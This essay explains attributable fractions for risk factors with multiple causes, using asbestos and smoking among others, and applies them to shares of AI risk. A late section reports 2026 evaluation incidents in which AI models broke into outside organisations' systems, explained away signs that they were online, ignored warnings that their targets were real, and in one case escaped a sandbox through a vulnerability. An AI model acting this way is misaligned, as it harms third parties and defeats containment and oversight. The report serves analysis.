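*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) recommends the same approach for whole populations. One of its examples is oral cancer in Taiwan, where 52% of men smoked and 19% chewed betel quid, a stimulant made with areca nut. Men who only smoked died of it at 2.09 times the rate of men who did neither, men who only chewed at 3.81 times, and men who did both at 9.49 times. Lee and Wu attribute 19.7% of the deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to betel quid alone, 27.1% to the interaction and 34.7% to neither.

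Lee and Wu point out that a fully successful programme to eliminate betel quid would reduce deaths by 45.6%, because it would prevent the 27.1% due to the interaction as well as the 18.5% due to betel quid alone. A reader could easily mistake the 18.5% for the full benefit.

Reporting every part separately also becomes unwieldy, because each extra cause doubles the number of parts. There are 32 parts with five causes and 1,024 with ten. And it does not give the single number per cause that a court dividing compensation would want.

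### Removing the causes in order

In 1995, Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed sequential attributable fractions. The first cause removed is assigned all the deaths its removal would prevent, and each later cause is assigned only the further reduction. Removing smoking first lowers the rate from 602 to 58, so smoking's share is 90.4%. Removing asbestos next lowers the rate to 11, so asbestos's share is 47/602, or 7.8%. If asbestos is removed first, its share is 79.6%, and smoking's is 112/602, or 18.6%.

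Both orders give a total of 98.2%, the joint attributable fraction. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) shows that the total never depends on the order. Every order starts at the actual rate and ends at the rate with none of the causes, so only the share assigned to each cause can differ.

Sequential fractions are useful when a health department acts on one cause after another. Benichou describes a French study of oesophageal cancer in which drinking at least 40 grams of alcohol a day accounted for 70.9% of cases and smoking at least 10 grams of tobacco a day accounted for 32.4%. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between people. Removing both causes would have prevented 86.2% of cases. If drinking had been removed first, removing smoking would have prevented a further 15.3% of the original cases, whereas if smoking had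 been removed first, removing drinking would have prevented a further 53.8%.

The calculation is harder when one cause affects another. A better diet, for example, can lower blood pressure. If everyone's diet improves, a later programme against high blood pressure will prevent fewer strokes, because the better diet has already prevented some and fewer people now have high blood pressure. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell note that the usual calculations allow for the prevented strokes but not for the change in blood pressure, which can bias the results. When causes form a chain like this, one can also divide the total by taking the causes in their order in the chain, as Mason and Tu (2008) do in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*.

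Smoking and asbestos have no such natural order. The insulators had both exposures, and nobody removed either one, so there is no particular reason to give smoking 90.4% rather than 18.6%.

### Averaging over every order

Eide and Gefeller also proposed a way to avoid choosing an order. The average attributable fraction is the mean of a cause's sequential fractions over all possible orders. Two causes have only two orders:

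smoking: (90.4% + 18.6%) / 2 = 54.5%

asbestos: (79.6% + 7.8%) / 2 = 43.7%

These also total 98.2%. Ten causes can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, but Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, explain that much of the calculation is redundant. A cause's contribution depends on which other causes have already been removed, not the order of their removal. With ten causes, that leaves 512 combinations of the other nine to consider for each cause.

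Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and use it to divide the gains from a joint project among the participants. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies it to the actions that lead up to an extreme event, lists four properties. Applied to causes of death, they are:

- The shares add up to the joint total.
- Two causes that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
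- A cause that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If the total combines several outcomes, such as lung cancer deaths and heart disease deaths, each cause's number of deaths is the sum of its numbers for the separate outcomes.

No other rule has all four properties. The interaction excess is 432 deaths, and removing either exposure would prevent all of them, so the requirement of equal shares assigns 216 to smoking and 216 to asbestos. Smoking's total is then 112 + 216 = 328 of the 602 deaths, or 54.5%, and asbestos's is 47 + 216 = 263, or 43.7%.

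Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, reach the same formula by considering individual cases. If only one exposure mattered in a case, they assign the whole case to it. If the case needed both exposures, or if either would have been enough, they divide the case equally between the two.

Nobody knows how many of the insulators' deaths were of each kind, but under this rule the shares don't depend on it. If either exposure alone would have been enough for 20 of the deaths, then to match the four rates, 452 must have needed both exposures and 92 must have needed smoking but not asbestos. Smoking gets all of the 92 and half of each of the other two groups, which is 92 + 226 + 10 = 328 deaths, the same as before. This still assumes that neither exposure ever prevents lung cancer.

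### What the average does not measure

If the men had never smoked but had still worked with asbestos, 90.4% of the deaths would have been prevented. If they had already avoided asbestos, never smoking would have prevented a further 18.6% of the deaths. The 54.5% is the average of these two figures, so it isn't the share prevented in either situation. It also doesn't measure the benefit of quitting, since men who quit keep some of the extra risk for years.

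A cause's average share also depends on which other causes the researcher includes. In the earlier example of people with three exposures that each multiply a disease rate by five, removing any one exposure would prevent 80% of the cases, however many exposures the researcher includes. If the researcher includes only one, its average share is 80%. With two, each gets 48%, and with all three, each gets about 33%.

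Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues suggest that average fractions may help in deciding which risk factors to target, but removing the factor with the largest average fraction does not always prevent the most cases. Imagine 100 cases of a disease, of which 60 needed both exposure A and exposure C, and the other 40 needed only exposure B. The average fractions are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for C. An official who could remove only one exposure, and chose the one with the largest average fraction, would remove B and prevent 40 cases. Removing either A or C would have prevented 60.

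This can't happen with only two causes, because averaging then lowers both shares by the same amount. For the insulators, each share falls by 35.9 percentage points, half of the 71.8% due to the interaction, so smoking's share stays 10.8 points larger than that of asbestos.

Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, an online guide, cites a comparison in which average fractions were judged more plausible than sequential ones. According to the guide, no statistical test can settle the choice, which makes sense because the two methods use the same data and differ only in how they assign credit.

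### Combining the shares by multiplication

Sometimes researchers know the share due to each cause but have no data on people with particular combinations of causes. To estimate the joint share, they often multiply the proportions of cases that would remain. If removing smoking leaves a proportion 1 − F₁ of the deaths, and removing asbestos leaves a proportion 1 − F₂ of whatever deaths there are at that point, then:

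joint fraction = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂)

Each additional cause adds another factor of the same kind. For the insulators, the formula gives 1 − 0.096 × 0.204, or 98.0%, close to the actual 98.2%.

The formula works only if removing asbestos prevents the same proportion of deaths whether or not people smoke. Among people with both exposures, this is true if the effects multiply. In a whole population, the exposures must also be independent, meaning that smokers are no more likely than others to work with asbestos. If a proportion p₁ of people smoke and p₂ work with asbestos, and these exposures multiply the background rate R0 by a and b, then:

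overall rate = R0 × [1 + p₁(a − 1)] × [1 + p₂(b − 1)]

Removing smoking turns the first bracket into 1 and leaves the other unchanged. The proportion of deaths that remains after removing both exposures is therefore the product of the proportions that remain after removing each one alone.

The formula gives too low an answer if the effects only add. In that case, the insulators with both exposures would have had a rate of 170. Smoking would account for 65.9% of their deaths and asbestos for 27.6%. Removing both would prevent 93.5%, the sum of the two, but the formula gives 75.3%.

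Separate shares can also be added directly if nobody has both exposures, according to a rule that Benichou attributes to the statistician Stephen Walter. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, a paper about shift work, appears to contradict this. In its example, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. Levin's formula gives shares of 16.7% and 37.5%, a total of 54.2%, but removing both exposures would prevent only 44.4% of cases. These shares are too large because Levin's formula, applied to one exposure at a time, leaves out the extra cases due to the other and so divides by too small a total. The correct shares are 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to 44.4%.

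Researchers often use the multiplication formula even when they doubt that its conditions are met. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene*, an analysis of 145 countries, uses it for diarrhoea but says that treating the risk factors as independent is probably an oversimplification. For example, promoting handwashing is unlikely to work where people don't have enough water.

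### Rescaled shares in dementia research

In a widely cited estimate, Gill Livingston and colleagues attribute 40% of dementia to 12 risk factors that people or governments could change. Welberry, Tisdell and colleagues explain the method behind such estimates in *Have We Been Underestimating Modifiable Dementia Risk?* (2023). To avoid overestimating the total when risk factors overlap, researchers multiply each factor's share by a weight below 1. The weight is lower for factors that tend to occur together, such as obesity and high blood pressure. Researchers then combine the reduced shares with the multiplication formula.

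Welberry and colleagues argue that this adjustment goes in the wrong direction. They imagine ten people, of whom two smoke and five have hearing loss, including one smoker. Smoking multiplies the risk of dementia by 1.6 and hearing loss multiplies it by 1.9, and the effects multiply when someone has both. Together, the two risk factors account for 38.4% of the total risk. If both smokers had hearing loss, this share would rise to 40.4%, because two people would have the combined risk instead of one, but the weights would lower the estimate.

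The weights also depend on how many patterns the researchers use to summarize the correlations between risk factors, and the usual cut-off for that number is arbitrary. Welberry and colleagues estimate that 55.7% of dementia is due to the 12 risk factors, using people's actual combinations of risk factors and assuming that the effects only add. They calculate that 40% could be right only if the combined effects were less than additive. That is possible, but the weights are not evidence for it because they only measure how often risk factors occur together.

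### Sorting cases by type

Some percentages must add up to 100% because each case belongs to exactly one type. Of the 45 men who died of cancer of the lung or its lining in Selikoff's first study of insulators, 42 (93%) had lung cancer and three (7%) had mesothelioma. Each death was counted in only one group, so the residual argument works here. If 93% of the deaths were from lung cancer, at most 7% could have been from mesothelioma.

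These percentages do not show what caused the cancers. The men died of these cancers at 6.8 times the expected rate, so at face value asbestos accounted for about 85% of the 45 deaths. Most of those must have been lung cancers, since only three men had mesothelioma. Someone who thought asbestos caused only mesothelioma would put asbestos's share at 7% and miss most of the deaths it caused.

Deaths can also be sorted by cause, but the groups have to be combinations of causes, as in the four-part split. If the only groups are "smoking" and "asbestos", a death that required both belongs in both groups.

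### Is a sum above 100% a mistake?

Some epidemiologists think the shares can be made to add up to 100%. Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, write of sums above 100%, "Clearly, this makes no sense," and conclude that the attributable fraction needs correcting. Lee and Wu object to a set of worldwide estimates for oesophageal cancer: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 18.6% for high body mass index, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. They say the total, 115.8%, exceeds the theoretical maximum and leaves no room for other causes. They use the multiplication formula to calculate that the five factors together account for 74.6% of deaths.

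The 74.6% is a better estimate of what removing all five would achieve, if the formula's conditions hold. But the original sum does not exceed any real maximum, because each of the five percentages describes the effect of removing one and leaving the rest in place. The objection that the sum leaves no room for other causes is the same as the residual argument.

Other researchers accept sums above 100%. According to Columbia Public Health, they include Rowe and colleagues and Charles Poole, who reason that several risk factors can contribute to the same disease. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, treats the overlap as an advantage because it offers more than one way to prevent a case. Krieger goes further and considers it a fallacy to try to make causes add up to 100%.

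The uncorrected shares are the right ones for decisions about prevention. An official who used asbestos's average share of 43.7% would expect asbestos controls to prevent 263 deaths per 100,000 man-years among insulators who smoked, when the correct figure is 479. The official might then reject controls that were worth their cost.

A corrected share is useful when there is a fixed amount to divide, such as compensation for one worker. Chen and Lee divide an interaction in half only when assigning legal liability. To estimate the effect of an intervention, they count in full every pathway to disease that it would block. Two interventions can block the same pathway, so their estimated effects can also add up to more than 100%.

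| Calculation for the insulators | Smoking | Asbestos | Total | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each exposure removed by itself | 90.4% | 79.6% | 170% | Deciding whether to act on one exposure |
| Smoking removed first | 90.4% | 7.8% | 98.2% | Judging what asbestos controls would add |
| Asbestos removed first | 18.6% | 79.6% | 98.2% | Judging what preventing smoking would add |
| Average over both orders | 54.5% | 43.7% | 98.2% | Dividing credit or blame equally where both exposures mattered |
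| Four-part split | 18.6% alone | 7.8% alone | 100%, with 71.8% interaction and 1.8% background | Showing how much the shares overlap |

Even when responsibility has to be divided, the death rates don't determine how to divide it. Luo and colleagues apply several rules to a Norwegian study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos, 0.95% with smoking and 4.51% with both. Equal division gives smoking 52% of the responsibility and asbestos 46%. A rule that treats negligent exposure at work as more blameworthy gives asbestos 56% to 57% and smoking 40% to 41%. A rule that assigns more blame to smoking gives it 61% to 62%. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to people who know the legal or medical context.

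Courts can also decline to divide responsibility. Luo and colleagues describe a 2011 mesothelioma case in which asbestos exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18% over the risk from general background exposure. The attributable fraction for the work exposure was therefore about 15%, but the UK Supreme Court assigned that exposure full responsibility.

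## What could it mean that a stated share of AI risk is due to one source?

People who worry about AI disagree about where the danger comes from. Some point to misaligned goals, where an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Others point to misuse, where people use AI to do harm, or to competitive pressure, where companies or countries cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind. If these people are right, each of these is a source of AI risk, meaning a condition that raises the probability of a catastrophe.

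If someone says that 70% of AI risk is due to misaligned goals, the 70% could measure several things. It could be the share of catastrophes that are of a certain type, or the share of the risk that would disappear without misaligned goals. It could also be an average of such shares over the different orders in which sources of risk could be removed, or just a share of the entries in a database. Which of these it measures determines whether we can conclude that everything else accounts for at most 30%, the kind of inference Cole made about smoking.

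Few people have published percentages of this kind. Most who give a number give a single probability for AI catastrophe as a whole. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes the post as a rare public breakdown of the risk. More recent examples include a 2025 web page apparently written by a language model and some figures from databases at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

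### Shares by type

In his post *My views on "doom"*, Christiano gives a 46% probability that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Of the 46 percentage points, 22 are for an AI takeover and 9 are for most people dying in some other way, for example in a more destructive war. The other 15 are for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia. He warns that the numbers are rough and change as he thinks of new considerations. Taken at face value, they make AI takeover 48% of the total.

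This is a share by type, like the shares of lung cancer and mesothelioma among the insulators' deaths. Christiano counts under each heading only what the earlier ones leave out, so every catastrophe belongs to exactly one type and the shares must add up to 100%. The residual argument works here because if 48% of the catastrophes are takeovers, the other 52% are something else.

But the 48% doesn't measure how much any particular source contributes. Competitive pressure isn't one of Christiano's types, yet a takeover might happen because a company released a system too early, and a war might start because two countries were racing to build AI systems. Pressure could be necessary for most of the catastrophes of every type. Preventing all takeovers might also lower the total by less than 22 percentage points, because in some cases a war would happen instead.

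EA Crux Project's *AI Risk Portfolio Analysis* (2025) uses a more typical wording: "misalignment accounts for 40-70% of AI existential risk". (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) It gives misuse 15% to 35% and structural risks 10% to 25%. Structural risks come from the way companies, governments and markets behave, rather than from one faulty system or bad actor. This seems to be the machine-written page, so its numbers are not evidence, but a phrase like "accounts for" leaves readers to guess which kind of share is meant.

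The ranges suggest that the three shares are parts of one total. With misalignment at the bottom of its range and the other two at the top, they add up to 40 + 35 + 25 = 100%. With misalignment at the top and the other two at the bottom, they add up to 95%. However, the analysis is meant to recommend how to divide funding among different kinds of safety work, and shares by type are a poor guide to that. Someone deciding how much to spend on structural risks needs to know how far the total risk would fall if the structural problems were smaller. That reduction would include any catastrophes listed under misalignment that would not have happened without competitive pressure.

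Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a 2026 project that can produce both kinds of number. He and other participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, arranged the ways AI could cause a catastrophe as a tree, and users enter their own probability for each pathway. If the pathways don't overlap, their shares of the total probability add up to 100%. Users can also change one assumption and see how much the total changes. This is closer to asking what would happen without a given source, and the result may differ from that source's share.

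### Counts of entries

Researchers at MIT maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks that they collected from 74 existing lists and classification schemes (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). They label each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and when the risk occurs. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, reports this finding from the repository: "Most risks were attributed to AI systems rather than to humans (51% versus 34%)."

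The 51% is the proportion of entries with a certain label, though a reader could easily take it to mean that AI systems are responsible for about half of the danger. The shares add up to 100% once we include the 15% of entries with neither label. An entry about a minor nuisance counts as much as one about human extinction. Slattery and colleagues note that different lists use different words for the same concern, so one risk can appear many times.

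The percentages can change even if AI doesn't become more or less dangerous. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the team added nine more lists that December, with about 200 new categories of risk, bringing the total to over 1,700. Suppose 51% of the roughly 1,500 earlier entries had the AI label and none of the new ones did. The additions alone would lower the share to 45%.

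The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* covers reported events rather than possible ones. It puts 35% of all incidents under malicious actors and reports that, for 2025, "the proportion of incidents attributed to malicious actors is much higher at 57%". Most of the 426 incidents in the category are fairly ordinary crimes, with 329 involving fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

The 57% comes from counting incidents such as scams, so it can't show whether misuse is the largest part of AI risk. A catastrophe could come from something that has produced few incidents so far. The rise in malicious actors' share is also hard to interpret. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, tools for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a dramatic increase since 2022. The rise might therefore mainly reflect cheap tools for imitating people,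 or journalists' interest in those tools.

The label "malicious actors" also leaves out other causes of the same incidents. A voice-cloning scam needs both a criminal and a tool that will clone the voice. If the tool's developer could have prevented the scam with better safeguards, the scam was due to the missing safeguards as well as the criminal.

### An invented example

To work out how much of the risk would disappear without a source, we need to know how likely a catastrophe is with and without it. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the following numbers are invented.

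Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1% with neither competitive pressure nor misaligned AI goals, 2% with competitive pressure only, 4% with misaligned goals only, and 20% with both. Suppose also that the probability of competitive pressure is 60%, the probability of misaligned goals is 30%, and the two are independent.

| Situation | Probability of the situation | Probability of catastrophe in it | Contribution to total risk |
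|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 1% | 0.28% |
| Competitive pressure only | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 2% | 0.84% |
| Misaligned goals only | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 4% | 0.48% |
| Both sources | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 20% | 3.60% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 5.20% |

If AI systems never had misaligned goals, only competitive pressure could raise the risk above 1%, and the total would be:

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.6%

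This is 3.6 points lower than 5.2%, so misaligned goals account for 3.6/5.2, or 69% of the risk. If there were never any competitive pressure, the total would be:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%

Competitive pressure therefore accounts for 3.3/5.2, or 63%. Removing both sources would leave a risk of 1%, a reduction of 81%.

The two separate shares add up to 133% because, as with the insulators, both include the interaction excess. When both sources are present, this excess is 15 of the 20 points of risk (20 − 1 − 1 − 3). Both are present with probability 0.18, so the excess adds 2.7 points to the total risk, or 52% of it. Counting that 52% twice raises the sum from 81% to 133%.

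In the situation with both sources, the shares are 90% and 80%, as they are for the insulators who smoked. The shares of the total risk are lower because some of that risk comes from situations with only one source or neither.

### "At most 31% is anything else"

Misaligned goals account for 69% of the risk and competitive pressure for 63%, so ending competitive pressure would lower the probability of catastrophe by 3.3 percentage points. A foundation that heard only the first figure might assume that everything else accounts for at most 31%. It would then expect ending competitive pressure to lower the probability by at most 1.6 points, about half the true reduction, and might turn down a project that was well worth funding.

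The 31% limit applies only in a world without misaligned goals, just as the 10% limit for lung cancer applied only in a world without smoking. In that world, ending competitive pressure would lower the risk by only 0.6 points, from 1.6% to 1%.

The same invented numbers give other shares if "due to" means something else. Suppose an analyst counts every catastrophe in which misaligned goals were present as a misalignment catastrophe. These make up (0.48 + 3.60)/5.2, or 78% of all catastrophes, and the other 22% belong to a second type. This share is higher than the 69% because some of the catastrophes with misaligned goals would have happened without them. Averaging over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, as some epidemiologists do to divide up credit, gives misaligned goals 43%.

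| Meaning of the share | Misaligned goals | Competitive pressure | Do the shares have to total 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes of a given type | 78% | Not a type here; the other type has 22% | Yes, if the types cover everything and don't overlap |
| Risk that would disappear without the source | 69% | 63% | No; here they total 133% |
| Average over orders of removal | 43% | 38% | No; they total the joint share, here 81% |
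| Entries in a database | Depends on the database | Depends on the database | Yes, if every entry has exactly one label |

Three people with identical beliefs could therefore say that misalignment is 78%, 69% or 43% of AI risk, and all be right. The average shares would total 100% only if a catastrophe were impossible when both sources were absent. Christiano's figures and MIT's belong in the first and last rows. None of the published figures described here is an average over orders.

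The share of the risk that would disappear without one source also depends on how likely the other source is. If the probability of competitive pressure were 0.1 instead of 0.6, misaligned goals would account for 55% of the risk and competitive pressure for 22%, a total of less than 100%. If competitive pressure were certain, the shares would be 73% and 74%. So two researchers could agree on how likely misaligned goals are, and on how dangerous they are with and without competitive pressure, but still attribute different shares of the risk to them, 55% and 73%, because they disagree about how likely competitive pressure is.

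As with the factory dust, the share doesn't show how large the danger is. If all four probabilities of catastrophe were divided by ten, the share would still be 69%.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies reported that their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The tests were meant to measure the models' hacking skills in a closed environment. In the incidents that Anthropic and Meta reported, a misconfiguration had given the models access to the internet. Irregular, an Israeli company, had provided or run the tests.

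Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three break-ins, each at a different organisation. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic concluded that many factors had contributed, but that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) This wording suggests that the more an incident was one kind of failure, the less it was the other.

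Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August. A spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation" (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta also said that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). This short account covers the misconfiguration and what the model did, but not whether a more cautious model would have stopped.

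Others named only one cause. The headline of The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) says the story "was never about the models". AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* cites an investigation by the US publication Effort, which said Anthropic and Irregular "bear all of the responsibility". According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said a configuration problem was at fault rather than models getting around safeguards.

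These could be reasonable views about who should be held responsible for the harm, since nobody can sue a model, but they are incomplete as claims about causes. If a correct configuration would have prevented the break-ins, the misconfiguration was necessary for them. The models' behaviour may also have been necessary.

### What the break-ins required

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The company still believed that the incidents "would not have occurred had the environments been isolated from the internet as intended", but it now also described "a second failure in the form of misaligned behavior". The models had tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and they had kept working on their task even when this could do harm.

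If the misconfiguration and the models' behaviour were both necessary for these incidents, each accounts for 100% of them. The shares then add up to 200%, as they do in the example of the fowl with yellow shanks.

The evidence about the misconfiguration is strong, because the models reached the internet by a route that should have been closed. But an open route was not enough by itself. In its first review, Anthropic looked at 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have got online, and only six involved a break-in. (Many of the others may have had no working connection, or given the model no reason to use one.) Models can also sometimes get out of a closed environment. The Star reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet during a test by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. The 100% for the misconfiguration therefore applies to the incidents at Anthropic, and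 probably the one at Meta, but not to every break-in of this kind.

The share due to the models' behaviour is harder to quantify because we have to choose what the model would have done instead, just as we have to choose a level of blood pressure to compare with. The share is 100% almost by definition if the alternative is a model that never attacks a system without clear permission, but it can be lower if the alternative is another existing model.

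Anthropic built a simulated test based on the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Replacing Mythos 5 with either of them would have prevented (80 − 30)/80, or about 63%, of the harmful runs.

The difference was larger in another incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 tried and failed to attack an outside software project in July. When Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Using one of those models instead would have prevented at least 84% of the attacks in these runs.

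These experiments make the comparison needed for an attributable fraction, because they change the model and keep the test the same. They are still only a rough guide to the real incidents. Before doing anything harmful in the simulated test, the newer models always stated correctly that it was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do elsewhere. A replay that starts partway through also keeps whatever the original model had already done.

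The models in the three July incidents also behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In the original run, an unreleased research model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but only after it had broken in. In most replays it carried on, so chance seems to have mattered too.

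The instructions may have been another necessary condition. Effort found that the hacking stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems. This shows that better instructions could have prevented some of the attacks, but not that the testing environments were mainly to blame, as Effort concluded. In July, Anthropic had similarly said that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Kumari's report suggests that instructions and warnings don't always work, since Mythos 5 continued its attack on the software project after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

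Anthropic had also switched off the filters that block hacking in its released models. It calculated that these filters would have blocked all three July incidents, so their absence accounts for another 100%, and the total rises to 300%. But the test was itself a hacking exercise, so the filters would have blocked it almost as soon as it began. Attributing the incidents to the missing filters is therefore not much more informative than attributing them to running the test at all.

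Monitors that stop a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet are a more practical alternative, because they would let the rest of the test go ahead. Anthropic has since introduced such monitors and says they reliably detect this behaviour. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised questions about monitoring, containment, safeguards and the decision to reduce guardrails during tests. Meta could improve any of these without deciding what percentage of the incident each one caused.

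Databases that allow only one cause per entry would lose this information. Suppose a hundred break-ins all required both a misconfigured test and a reckless model, and someone recorded each as a human error. AI systems would account for 0% of the entries, even though a more careful model would have prevented every break-in.

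## How far does the lung cancer case carry over to AI risk?

The arithmetic carries over completely because it works for any probabilities. Anyone who accepts the probabilities in the invented AI example has to accept that misaligned goals account for 69% of the risk and competitive pressure for 63%.

AI risk has no equivalent of the lung cancer evidence. Selikoff and his colleagues followed thousands of men and counted deaths, but nobody can observe four groups of worlds, with competitive pressure, misaligned goals, both or neither, and count the catastrophes in each. Every probability in the AI example is therefore a judgement. Because there is only one world, a source's share of AI risk is the proportion by which someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would fall if that source were absent, rather than a share of actual cases.

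### Judgements in place of death rates

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, made estimates of this kind in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about events that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. He put the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He also described existential risk factors, which are conditions that raise this risk even if they could not cause such a catastrophe directly.

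Toby Ord's main example is war between great powers. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he imagines pressing a button that rules out such a war for a century. He thinks this would remove about a tenth of the total risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by about one in 60. The tenth is an attributable fraction, based on judged probabilities instead of death rates. Ord adds that the shares for different factors "don't have to add to one", because they overlap. He measures each share with all the other factors still in place.

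Ord's one-in-ten figure is a guess, as he says himself. *A critique of The Precipice*, a reply by four writers, objects that his probabilities rest on intuition and expert opinion about events that have never happened. The writers also see no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. They could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

Splitting such a guess into steps can make it easier to examine. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) does this for a future with a great power war before 2100 and a future without one. Most of the risk in the model comes from new weapons.

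| If somebody invents such weapons | With a war | Without a war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody deploys them | 30% to 70% | 5% to 30% |
| Chance that deployment leads to catastrophe | 0.5% to 25% | 0.1% to 15% |

Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives a risk of 0.15% to 17.5% with a war and 0.005% to 4.5% without one. The extremes are unlikely, but these ranges are still far wider than those in the medical data. Even the least certain ratio for the insulators, the one for asbestos alone, was between about 2 and 11.

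Splitting the guess shows where people disagree, but it doesn't add evidence. According to poppinfresh, several academics who saw the model "kind of hated it", partly because it leaves out feedback. For example, new weapons can change the tension between countries as well as result from it.

### How much the sum can move

In the AI example, the most important number is the 20% probability of catastrophe when both sources are present. It is also one of the hardest to judge. The following table varies only that number.

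| Probability of catastrophe with both | Total risk | Due to misaligned goals | Due to competitive pressure | Sum | Removed by ending both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 36% | 24% | 60% | 60% |
| 8% | 3.0% | 47% | 38% | 85% | 67% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 69% | 63% | 133% | 81% |
| 40% | 8.8% | 82% | 78% | 160% | 89% |

If the risk with both sources present is 5%, their effects only add, so there is no excess risk from interaction to count twice. If it is 8%, their effects multiply, since pressure doubles the background risk of 1% and misaligned goals quadruple it. Even then, the shares total only 85%, because much of the risk comes from situations with one source or neither.

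The two shares add up to more than 100% when the probability with both sources present is above about 10.6%. The total risk would be 1.6% without misaligned goals and 1.9% without pressure. If the actual total is T%, removing one source or the other would lower it by T − 1.6 or T − 1.9 percentage points. These two reductions add up to more than T when T is above 3.5%, the total reached when the probability with both sources is about 10.6%.

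Two people could therefore agree on everything else in the example and still disagree about whether the shares total 60% or 160%. The insulators' shares, by contrast, totalled well over 100% even after large changes to the uncertain rates. Anyone who claims that the shares for AI overlap heavily has to defend a specific judgement about what happens when both sources are present.

### When one source makes another likelier

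Smoking does not cause asbestos exposure, since an insulator who had never smoked would have breathed the same dust. Competitive pressure, however, may well make misaligned goals more likely, because a company in a hurry has less time to find out what goals its system has.

Suppose that ending competitive pressure would also lower the probability of misaligned goals from 0.3 to 0.2. The remaining risk would be:

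0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%

This is lower than the 1.9% that would remain if misaligned goals stayed as common as before, and the share due to pressure rises from 63% to 69%.

That calculation simplifies by keeping the present total at 5.2%. If pressure makes misaligned goals more likely, the two also occur together more often than they would by chance. For misaligned goals to have a probability of 0.2 without pressure and 0.3 overall, their probability with pressure must be about 0.37. The total risk is then 5.8%, and pressure's share is 72%. If pressure ended but misaligned goals somehow stayed as common as they are now, pressure's share would be 67%.

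Anyone who states a share therefore has to say whether the other source is held fixed. To estimate what ending competitive pressure would achieve, we should include the resulting drop in misaligned goals, which gives 72%. The 67% figure holds misaligned goals fixed, so it leaves out this part of the benefit.

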